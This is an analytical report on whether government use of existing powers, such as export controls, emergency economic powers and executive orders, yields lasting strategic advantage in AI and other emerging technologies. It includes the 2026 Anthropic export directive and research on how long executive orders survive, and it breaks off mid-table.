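# Near-term government policy and long-term strategic advantage in emerging technologies

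## The question and the terms it needs

In October 2022 the US government began requiring a licence to export certain advanced computing chips, and equipment for making them, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, wrote the rule under existing law. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it cited China's announced aim of leading the world in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030, along with more immediate military concerns.

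Governments often apply powers they already hold, such as export licensing, public purchasing, research grants and visas, to technologies whose largest effects are years away. They hope their country will be better placed when those effects come. People who argue over whether this works often mean different things by "works". A lawyer may call a rule a success because the courts upheld it, while an economist may call the same rule a failure because rivals caught up anyway.

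### Terms

Scholars used the phrase *emerging technology* for decades without agreeing on its meaning. In *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) reviewed 501 social-science publications with the phrase or a variant in their titles, along with works those publications cited, and based their own definition on the 12 core works that offered one. They define an emerging technology as one that is radically new, grows relatively fast, remains recognisable as a distinct technology over time, and could have a considerable effect on the economy or society. Most of that effect is still to come, so it is uncertain and ambiguous. This is awkward for governments, because by the time the uncertainty clears, the technology is no longer emerging.

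A *speculative capability* is a technical ability that does not yet exist and whose arrival, date or form people dispute. Emerging technologies, by contrast, have "already moved beyond the purely conceptual stage", according to Stahl, whose definition is one of 12 that Rotolo and colleagues collected. AI includes both. Language models that write software are in daily use, whereas superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, is still a forecast.

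Officials do regulate close to the border. In August 2022 the same bureau put export controls on pressure gain combustion, a way of burning fuel that raises the pressure in the engine and could make gas turbines more than 10% more efficient. *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) states that the bureau had found no engine in production that used the method. It had found plenty of research, which was enough for it to impose the controls.

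*Existing authority* means a power that the executive can already use under current law. For American export controls, the main source is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, describes the Act as a broad grant of authority to the President and notes that, unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiry date. But under the policy statement in *Export Control Reform*, chapter 58 of title 50 of the United States Code (2019), officials may use controls only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary. They must also keep checking whether the controls harm American leadership in science and manufacturing.

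An agency may have more than one way to achieve the same goal. Section 1758 of the Act covers "emerging and foundational" technologies, two categories that the bureau now puts under a single label. Anyone using it must weigh how far foreign countries have already developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would work, and must also give the public a chance to comment. In October 2022 the bureau, citing urgency, declined to issue its chip rule under Section 1758 and invited comments after the controls had taken effect.

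*Strategic advantage* has no settled meaning. The UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* defined it as the country's ability to achieve its objectives compared with its competitors. *What is strategic advantage?*, from the Council on Geostrategy, calls this definition preliminary. It is also broad, since it covers any objective a country might have, including sporting ones. For technology policy, it is more useful to define strategic advantage narrowly, as a lasting edge in wealth, military power or influence that a state gains over its rivals from a technology.

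A *lead* is the distance between first and second place. Analysts measure it in time, in share of capacity or in capability, and they can disagree about how far ahead a country is because they use different measures. A country could own three quarters of the world's computing power for AI and still be only months ahead in the quality of its models. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that freely downloadable models have repeatedly closed the gap to the best ones within months.

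Governments also differ over how much lead they want. Three weeks before the chip rule took effect, Jake Sullivan, then US National Security Advisor, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, it now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike the old aim, the new one doesn't define a sufficient lead, which makes it hard to tell when a policy has succeeded.

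A country can also lead in a technology without gaining an advantage from it. Germany had radar early but used it poorly, a case that Ding and Dafoe discuss in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020). Whether a lead becomes an advantage depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy, an army or other countries. A lead turns into wealth or power as the technology spreads at home, but shrinks as rivals adopt it.

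Within seven months in 2025, American policy went from treating "diffusion" as something to ration to treating it as something to promote. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 was a plan to restrict access to computing power around the world. President Trump's administration rescinded it and published an AI Action Plan in July. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reprints parts of the plan with comments by CNAS staff. One of them, Janet Egan, reads the plan as making the export of the whole range of American AI products a cornerstone of leadership. The plan also treats slow adoption inside large American organisations as the main bottleneck.

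### Four questions in one

"Can policy now shape the long run?" sounds like one question and contains four:

- Does the government have the legal power to act?
- Does the action, or at least its effect, survive?
- Does it change the country's position relative to rivals, and not only its own output?
- Does the edge still count when the technology matures, that is, when its main uses and its standard form have settled?

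*Policy persistence* means that a rule or order is still in force years later. *Outcome persistence* means that the change it caused remains, even if the rule has gone. The Diffusion Framework had almost no policy persistence. A factory built with a subsidy may have a good deal of outcome persistence, because suppliers and skilled workers gather around it and stay when the money stops. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that early events change the eventual outcome.

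Strategic advantage depends on a nation's position relative to its rivals, which is the part that enthusiasts for research spending most easily forget. Ding and Dafoe rate how strategic an asset is by multiplying its importance, its externality (effects that buyers and sellers don't take into account) and what they call nationalization, the degree to which those effects stay within one nation instead of reaching its rivals. Medical research scores high on importance but low on nationalization, since the findings spread. A government may have excellent reasons to fund it, but gaining on a rival is rarely one of them.

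The four questions combine into a rough product:

**advantage at year T ≈ E × S × R**

E is the effect of the measure when the government takes it, S is the share of that effect that survives to year T, and R is the relevance of the surviving edge at year T, from 0 (nobody needs it any more) to 1 (it matters as much as ever). If the government lacks the legal power to take the measure, E is zero. E counts only changes in the country's position relative to its rival, so a measure that speeds up both by six months also has an E of zero.

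E also has to leave out whatever would have happened anyway. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) uses a similar product to value the long-run effects of an event. It multiplies the average extra value per unit of time that an event brings about, how long the resulting state of affairs lasts, and the fraction of that time due to the event. In the paper's example, a feature of the world would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have been present in the middle two regardless, so the event adds only the first and the last. The feature lasts four periods, half of them due to the event, and the extra periods are worth 4.5 on average, so the product is 4.5 × 4 × ½ = 9. Crediting the event with the feature's entire value would give 15. The paper's product adds up value over a whole lifetime, while the one above gives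 a position at a single date, but both should count only the difference made.

### An invented example

Suppose a country can take one of two measures (all the numbers are made up). An export ban would immediately put it 24 months further ahead of its rival, but the rival would find substitutes, so only 70% of the remaining effect would survive each year. A training programme for engineers would add only 4 months, but 95% of the remaining effect would survive each year. With either measure, the edge counts for half as much once the technology matures, because other things also matter by then, so R is 0.5. The table shows the advantage in months for different dates at which the technology might mature.

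| Technology matures in | Export ban | Training programme |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Year 6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Year 10 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

At the start, the ban is worth six times as much as the training programme. If the technology matures in year two, the ban is still worth more than three times as much. The two are worth the same shortly before year six, and by year ten the ban is worth less than a third as much as the programme. Ranking the measures therefore requires a view on when the technology will mature.

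Using an average date is also unsafe. Suppose the technology is equally likely to mature in year two or year ten. The average is year six, when the training programme is slightly better than the ban. But averaging the outcomes in years two and ten gives 3.1 months for the ban and 1.5 for the programme, because the ban does so well in the early case. MacAskill and colleagues similarly warn that the expected value of a product is not usually the product of the expected values. This matters here whenever survival and relevance are correlated. For instance, a control on one kind of chip may hold best in the futures where engineers no longer need that chip.

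The product leaves out two large things, the first of which is the rival's response. In a brief on technology strategy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, warns that countries may find ways round technology controls and that no such policy stays effective forever. Getting round a control only shrinks S, but a rival that builds a whole industry in response can turn the country's gain into a loss. If the invented ban led the rival to create a domestic supplier worth one month to it by year ten, the country would end about two thirds of a month worse off than if it had done nothing.

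The other omission is harm to one's own side. A firm that loses its customers in the rival country has less money for research, and foreign buyers who fear the next ban may look elsewhere. Subtracting these effects from E would not give a sound net effect, because a ban's benefit comes early while a rival's new industry may take a decade to appear, and a single survival rate cannot describe both. The product is much better for finding skipped steps in an argument than for producing a reliable estimate.

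### Advantage is not the same as benefit

Advantage is relative, so one state's gain is by definition another's loss. Safety and general welfare, however, can rise or fall for every state at once. A country can widen its lead by damaging a rival's industry more than its own, which leaves both poorer. It can also publish a medical discovery that saves lives everywhere and gain no advantage.

Official documents tend to join the two. In Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), President Trump made it US policy to sustain "global AI dominance in order to promote human flourishing", competitiveness and national security. The phrase "in order to" implies that dominance brings about flourishing, which could be true for Americans but not for others, or only for some uses of AI. Dominance can also get in the way of influence. In the CNAS commentary, Vivek Chilukuri points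 to a tension between publicly calling for dominance and wanting allies to build on American technology, when foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud providers.

Safety can conflict with advantage more directly. CSET lists three goals for technology and national security policy (driving innovation, impeding adversaries, and deploying technology safely and in line with democratic values) and observes that safety rules are often at odds with innovation. Its analysts think it makes sense for American leaders to favour innovation, since most companies at the cutting edge of AI are based in the United States. That is a sound argument about who gains from looser rules, but it has no bearing on how much testing a system needs before people rely on it. A country with a lead might in principle use the extra time to test more for safety, but it would have to choose to do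 so. Evidence that a measure produced a lasting advantage therefore doesn't establish that the measure was a good idea.

### Why the evidence is mostly American and mostly about AI

The United States has more to withhold than other countries. Chilukuri finds that it has leadership or leverage at virtually every level of AI, from chips to applications. Its presidents and agencies also act through dated, public rules and orders, so their attempts are easy to follow. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on AI innovation and security, is one of a series. Successive administrations have also undone one another's measures, so the American record offers unusually many tests of whether a measure survives a change of administration.

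The record is short, however. The chip controls were four years old in October 2026, so evidence on effects that last for decades has to come from older technologies and other countries.

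## What governments can do without a new law

No American statute gives the President a general power to license AI systems. An administration that wants to control one has to use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as wartime production or the sale of sensitive goods abroad. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* surveys the laws that could apply to frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. The Institute wrote it while the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI was in force. It groups the laws by whether officials could step in at the stage of hardware (the chips), creation (training the model) or release. It concluded that a complete system for tracking and licensing all three would need new legislation, but that existing laws could supply parts of it.

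### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can require an export licence because of the item, the recipient or the intended use. It keeps lists of controlled items and of suspect companies. Its rules also cover unlisted items in some cases, such as when the exporter knows that they will help someone make missiles or nuclear weapons. Sharing technology within the United States can also count as an export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the rules treat this as a *deemed export* to China.

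The Commerce Department's fastest tool is the "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers, and often as a step towards a public rule.

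These powers generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain without restriction, and in the 1990s courts struck down rules against publishing encryption software because they violated free speech. The Commerce Department therefore has more power over a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) a company keeps secret than over one that anybody can download.

### Emergency economic powers

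The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or citizen after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Presidents have declared 71 national emergencies since 1976, according to a count the Institute cites, and this Act was the sole or main basis for 65 of them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department relied on the Act to propose that cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report any who might be training a powerful model.

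The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not cover purely domestic dealings or "informational materials", a category that might include model weights. The Supreme Court set a further limit in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The ruling did not affect the power to block transactions, which the Act expressly grants and which would probably be the legal basis for a measure against AI exports.

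### The Defense Production Act

A President can use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, for "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly broadened. The Act lets officials prioritise government orders over a company's other orders, subsidise production and demand information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used it to speed up the supply of masks and ventilators. The Biden administration used the information power to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests. Officials had mostly used that power for one-off surveys of an industry, but these reports had no end date. Some Republicans and industry lobbyists questioned whether the requirement was legal, partly on the grounds that the Act is about production, not restriction.

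A more drastic step would be to ration chips so that only approved developers received them. The text of the Act arguably allows this, but no administration has used the rationing power since the end of the Cold War. Congress must also renew the Act periodically, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, though officials were still threatening to use the Act in February 2026.

### Foreign investment review

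The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review foreign investments in American businesses. If it finds a threat to national security, it can recommend that the President block or undo the deal. A Pentagon report had warned that Chinese investors were avoiding review by taking small stakes in start-ups, and in 2018 Congress extended the committee's authority to minority stakes in companies that develop critical technologies. The committee has no authority over a company that raises its money from American investors, or over what any company chooses to release.

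### Purchasing and supply-chain risk

The President can set terms for federal contracts as long as they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing, a test that courts apply leniently. A contract could require a supplier to test its models before release, and perhaps also to avoid doing business with companies that don't. But a company can escape the terms by giving up government work. Conditions on grants are harder to impose by executive order because that power belongs mainly to Congress.

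The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier as a *supply-chain risk* under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, when there is a risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a national security system. Officials must consult colleagues, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. They can then keep the supplier out of sensitive military and intelligence systems, but they cannot use the section to bar it from other agencies or to stop defence contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work.

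In early 2026 the Pentagon used this power against an American company. It wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), threatened that if the company didn't agree by a deadline, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it, an inconsistency that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later held against the government. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology,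 and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the courts reached different results on them. On 27 August the California court ruled that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful. It found that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk, that the ban on contractors exceeded the statute, and that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. The other designation rested on section 4713 of title 41, which Anthropic (2026) described in its appeal brief as a separate authority. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national security work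 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems despite losing in California. When powers overlap, an administration that loses under one statute can still achieve much of the same result under another. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA called the appeals ruling troubling because it widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

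### Voluntary standards and testing

Agencies can invite companies to cooperate without a special trigger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that those agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public reporting. Companies can also decline to take part. The Defense Production Act gives them one reason to participate, because it shields companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the President approves. Rival developers could use this protection to share safety research or agree on a pause.

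The table applies the Institute's three stages to the powers that can bind companies. Officials have made or proposed some of the uses listed, and the rest are possibilities.

| Power | Hardware | Creation | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | License chip exports (in use) | License exports of some AI training software (in use) | License foreign access to a model (used in June 2026) |
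| Emergency economic powers | Block foreign deals in chips | Make cloud companies report foreign training (proposed in 2024) | Require safety tests before sales abroad |
| Defense Production Act | Subsidise chip components (authorised in 2023) | Demand reports on training and tests (used in 2024) | Shield shared safety standards from antitrust suits |
| Foreign investment review | Block purchases of chip companies (used) | Review foreign stakes in AI companies (in use) | None |
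| Contract terms | Require reports of chip purchases | Require safe training practices | Require certification before release |

### The June 2026 directive

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but withheld it from general release. On 2 June President Trump responded to such models with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs the National Security Agency to set, through a classified process, the level of hacking ability that makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The scheme is voluntary, and section 3(c) bars reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting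 requirement".

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent it an "is informed" letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was switching both models off for everyone.

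Lutnick's stated reason, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of what prompted the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass, and that the US government had helped test the safeguards before the launch. Officials gave Anthropic their evidence verbally, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

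The shutdown hit customers and governments that had no part in the dispute. Allies lost tools they had been using for cyber work, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court to set the order aside.

Three days later Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter and promised to work with the government on standards for future releases. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* reported that the filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* noted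 that Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether participating developers could share their models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

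### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable's users sent requests over the internet to Anthropic's computers, which ran the model and sent back answers. The users never received the model itself. The directive is therefore lawful only if that exchange, or at least the prospect of it, counts as an export.

The Commerce Department had long taken the opposite view of cloud software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department's export bureau did not treat remote use as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

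Lutnick's directive was also much wider than the regulation it cited. The regulation concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, but the directive covered every foreign national, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve even a nurse in Canada.

The government's best argument may rest on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access begins to resemble export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a counterexample from software, where the deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs even though engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct source code from them. Rozenshtein considers another theory. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop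 or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to build a cyberweapon might qualify. That would support a control on dangerous answers, but it would not easily justify a ban on all foreign use.

Commerce would have had a stronger legal case if it had controlled only the weights. But ordinary users never access the weights, so such an order would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

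After *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which weakens any claim by Commerce that it can decide for itself what "export" means. However, the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, so a challenger has to show that Commerce went beyond its statute altogether or violated the Constitution.

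Judges are also wary of interfering in security matters. When the appeals court in Washington declined in April 2026 to suspend the supply-chain label, it weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Legion's suit might have tested the export question, but a week after Legion filed, Commerce lifted the order, which was most of what the company wanted a judge to undo.

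### Licensing in practice

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. Criticism also came from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes the events of June as confirmation of its writer's prediction, made when Trump signed that month's order, that the order's voluntary programme would become compulsory in practice.

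The Anthropic directive did not legally contradict the order signed ten days earlier, though the Center calls it a stark contradiction and politically it was one. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from treating that section of the order as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves the authority agencies have under other laws, and Commerce relied on one of those laws.

Calling the arrangement a licensing system slightly overstates the evidence, which comes from two companies in one summer. But a request is voluntary only if a company can safely refuse it, and by 26 June OpenAI had seen what could happen to a competitor. An ordinary licensing system would at least include published criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal.

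The largest developers may not mind, because the order has them help design the framework and choose the trusted partners who get early access. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that this role could entrench them against smaller competitors.

### Speed and its price

The main advantage of existing powers is speed. Commerce took two models offline within hours and could change course quickly once it was satisfied, whereas Congress might have needed years to pass a law. Existing powers also let agencies regulate AI in industries they already understand. CSET examined commercial aviation and found that the Federal Aviation Administration's existing powers were broadly sufficient to govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control, with gaps in areas such as software assurance and pilot licensing. Across the government, CSET worried more about a shortage of expert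 staff and of reliable ways to test AI systems, which a new legal power would not supply by itself.

Old statutes also tend to offer blunt remedies. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that the government has no standard process for judging a frontier model's risks and no proportionate response when it finds them. In June, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation steps in its own statute. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had conducted a review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

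The government could have been less secretive. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models caused concern. Because the settlement with Anthropic was private, other companies learned that the government could shut a model down but not what would make it do so. The Center for Data Innovation warns that these companies may respond by telling the government less about weaknesses they find.

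Foreign buyers have reason to be cautious too, since the June order showed that Washington could cut off a service to friendly countries without warning. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) predicts that limits on release could help Chinese competitors win foreign sales. Stratfor made that forecast during the 18-day shutdown, which was too short for most large customers to change suppliers. But customers choosing a supplier for the next ten years will consider that Lutnick kept the option of ordering another shutdown.

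Legal doubt did little to weaken the order. Anthropic complied the same evening, and the order ended before any court ruled on it. Such doubt does more to weaken a measure that must last for years to produce an advantage, because companies and foreign governments will plan for the possibility that a judge strikes it down.

### China's export licensing law

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, gives the state similar tools. Officials can require licences for goods, technologies and services to protect national security or, more loosely, national "interests". The law covers transfers by Chinese citizens and organisations to foreigners as well as shipments abroad, much as the American deemed-export rule does. It also lets the government retaliate against countries that abuse export controls to China's detriment.

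China's export control law is stricter with officials in one respect. They must reassess temporary controls on unlisted items within two years, whereas Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". Companies have less recourse, however. A Chinese exporter that is refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the outcome is final.

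## Which executive actions last

A president can issue an executive order, or revoke a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which President Trump signed on the day he returned to office, revoked 78 of the Biden administration's orders and memoranda, including the 2023 order on AI.

Revoking an order doesn't necessarily undo its effects, so an order can have little policy persistence but a great deal of outcome persistence. In 2015, for example, President Obama ordered police forces to return some of the military equipment that the Pentagon had passed on to them, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. They did so within six months, and the Pentagon had most of it destroyed because the armed forces had no use for it. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but *Executive Action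 that Lasts*, by Lowande and Poznansky, found no general increase in the equipment in police hands afterwards.

### When presidents revoke orders

Most research on executive orders examines when presidents issue them, and only a few studies examine how long the orders last. These studies have mainly measured policy persistence, which is easier to observe than outcome persistence because the National Archives records what became of each order. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) applies survival analysis to orders from 1937 to 2013. This method estimates the risk that a president will revoke an order at each point after it is issued, so orders still in force also count as evidence.

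In Thrower's theory, an executive order's lifespan depends partly on how the president made it and partly on later politics. Orders tended to last longer if they rested on a recent statute or were signed under divided government, when the president's opponents control at least part of Congress. They were at greater risk once an ideological opponent of the president who signed them took office. *Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, Knowt's study notes on Thrower's article, puts the reduction in risk at 20% for divided government and 30% for statutory authority. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* suggests that orders made during conflict with Congress last because they are of higher quality and have more agreement behind them.

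Those percentages are uncertain. When Lowande and Poznansky rechecked the data, they found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. Correcting these errors left the results broadly similar, but adding or removing control variables could make an effect positive, negative or too small to detect. Disagreement between presidents was the most robust predictor of revocation.

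Presidents can also amend an order. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript, reports that presidents eventually altered half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31% and amending 21%, with some overlap. Fewer than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote the order, so an amended order usually survives in recognisable form.

### Orders that leave something behind

Lowande and Poznansky extended the record to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders, and found that presidents had never revoked about 75% of them. They wanted to know whether an order lasts longer when its results are hard to undo, a property they call *outcome immutability*. They counted an order as immutable if it did at least one of these things:

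- released property, people or information that the government could not readily get back, for example by selling land or declassifying files
- physically moved or altered property, for example by building a base
- set aside assets or people for a specific purpose, for example by reserving public land for wildlife.

An order that only laid down a procedure counted as mutable. For example, an order describing how to privatise federal infrastructure was mutable because it did not sell any particular road or bridge. Advisory commissions and task forces were also mutable, since they mostly produce recommendations, but a new office that performed a new function could count as immutable. Lowande and Poznansky classified 63% of the orders by matching phrases in the titles and read the rest without knowing who had signed them or when.

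About 41% of orders were immutable. Presidents revoked 21% of these and 30% of the others. After adjustment for political conditions, immutable orders were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked over the next full presidential term, when the average risk of revocation was 11%.

The gap doesn't measure how much of an order's effect survives. Some orders remain formally in force because a president gains little by revoking an order that has already served its purpose. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, almost a quarter of the revocations in Thrower's original data, and the White House described them as obsolete or inactive. Most had been inactive for years, although the archive listed them as in force.

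The coding also sometimes overstates how lasting an action is. It classifies titles about imposing sanctions as immutable and titles about continuing export controls as mutable, but a later president can lift both sanctions and export controls.

Lowande and Poznansky's case studies illustrate how the results of an executive action can limit what a successor can do. In January 2009 President Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison, which still held about 240 detainees, closed within a year. Prosecuting them was difficult because the Bush administration had gathered little evidence fit for a trial and had obtained some of its evidence through coercive interrogation. Other countries were reluctant to take the detainees, and Obama never closed the prison.

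President Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem was hard to reverse for other reasons. The government sold the ambassador's old residence, and moving back would have started a new diplomatic dispute. Joe Biden said during his 2020 campaign that he would not have made the move but would not reverse it. Lowande and Poznansky chose cases where they expected to find immutability, so they cannot show how common it is.

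Immutable orders have become rarer. They made up most orders until the early 1950s but only about one in five since the Reagan years. The government has less land to give away, and many modern orders, including much AI policy, tell agencies to start a process or change their rules.

### Evidence from close referendums

Studies of revocation leave out what would have happened without the order. Another president might have signed the same one a year later. Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford University, avoided this problem by studying referendums in US states. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprints his abstract in *Persistence in policy* (2023).

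Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that had gone to a referendum since 1900 in which the vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote probably resembles one that wins 49.5%, so comparing narrow wins with narrow losses shows the effect of passage. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, but so were just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed, because supporters had got them passed later. So about half of the narrowly passed policies still in force would probably have been in force even if they had failed at first.

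Most of the losing proposals that eventually passed did so in the early decades, and the gap between the groups then levelled off. A constant annual rate of decay fits this pattern badly. If 95% of an effect survived each year, as with the hypothetical training programme, only 36% would remain after 20 years and less than 1% after a century. A constant rate can therefore badly understate the remaining influence of a policy that has survived its first decades.

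Freitas-Groff argues that a referendum's result tends to last, whether the policy passed or failed, because campaigners and voters turn their attention elsewhere. The study found no evidence that passing a policy increased support for it. Passage mattered somewhat less in the long run when a policy had more news coverage before the campaign or directly affected more people.

### Does this apply to AI?

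According to Freitas-Groff, a measure is easier to dislodge when people keep arguing about it. Attention usually fades after a referendum, but attention to AI policy is growing. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of AI bills across the two chambers of Congress. Lobbying for the next Congress began within days of the November elections. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, described what the industry coalition Chamber of Progress hopes for from the Democratic majority that takes over in January 2027.

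An executive order is also less likely than a state law to survive because it is overlooked. Repealing a state law takes a new vote by the legislature or the public, whereas White House staff can add an order to a list for the president to revoke. The January 2025 list even included little-noticed orders on who runs the Department of Agriculture and other departments when their leaders are unavailable.

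That list also casts doubt on the historical averages, because it revoked 67 executive orders and 11 memoranda in a day. *Between Two Fires* counts 25 Clinton orders revoked by George W. Bush in his first year, nine Bush orders revoked by Obama in 2009 and 11 Obama orders revoked by Trump on taking office in 2017. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) reproduces a further order from March 2025 that listed 18 more actions. A single change of president doesn't establish a trend, but anyone planning an AI measure now should probably assume a revocation risk above 11% per term.

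Divided government may slow further changes to executive orders. *Between Two Fires* finds that presidents alter fewer orders when they face a hostile Congress or high public disapproval, because Congress and the public can punish them for it. If this pattern holds after January 2027, existing AI orders may be slightly less likely to change until the next president takes office.

### Four American AI measures

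The four measures below all began under President Biden and met a change of party in January 2025.

| Measure | What happened to it | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
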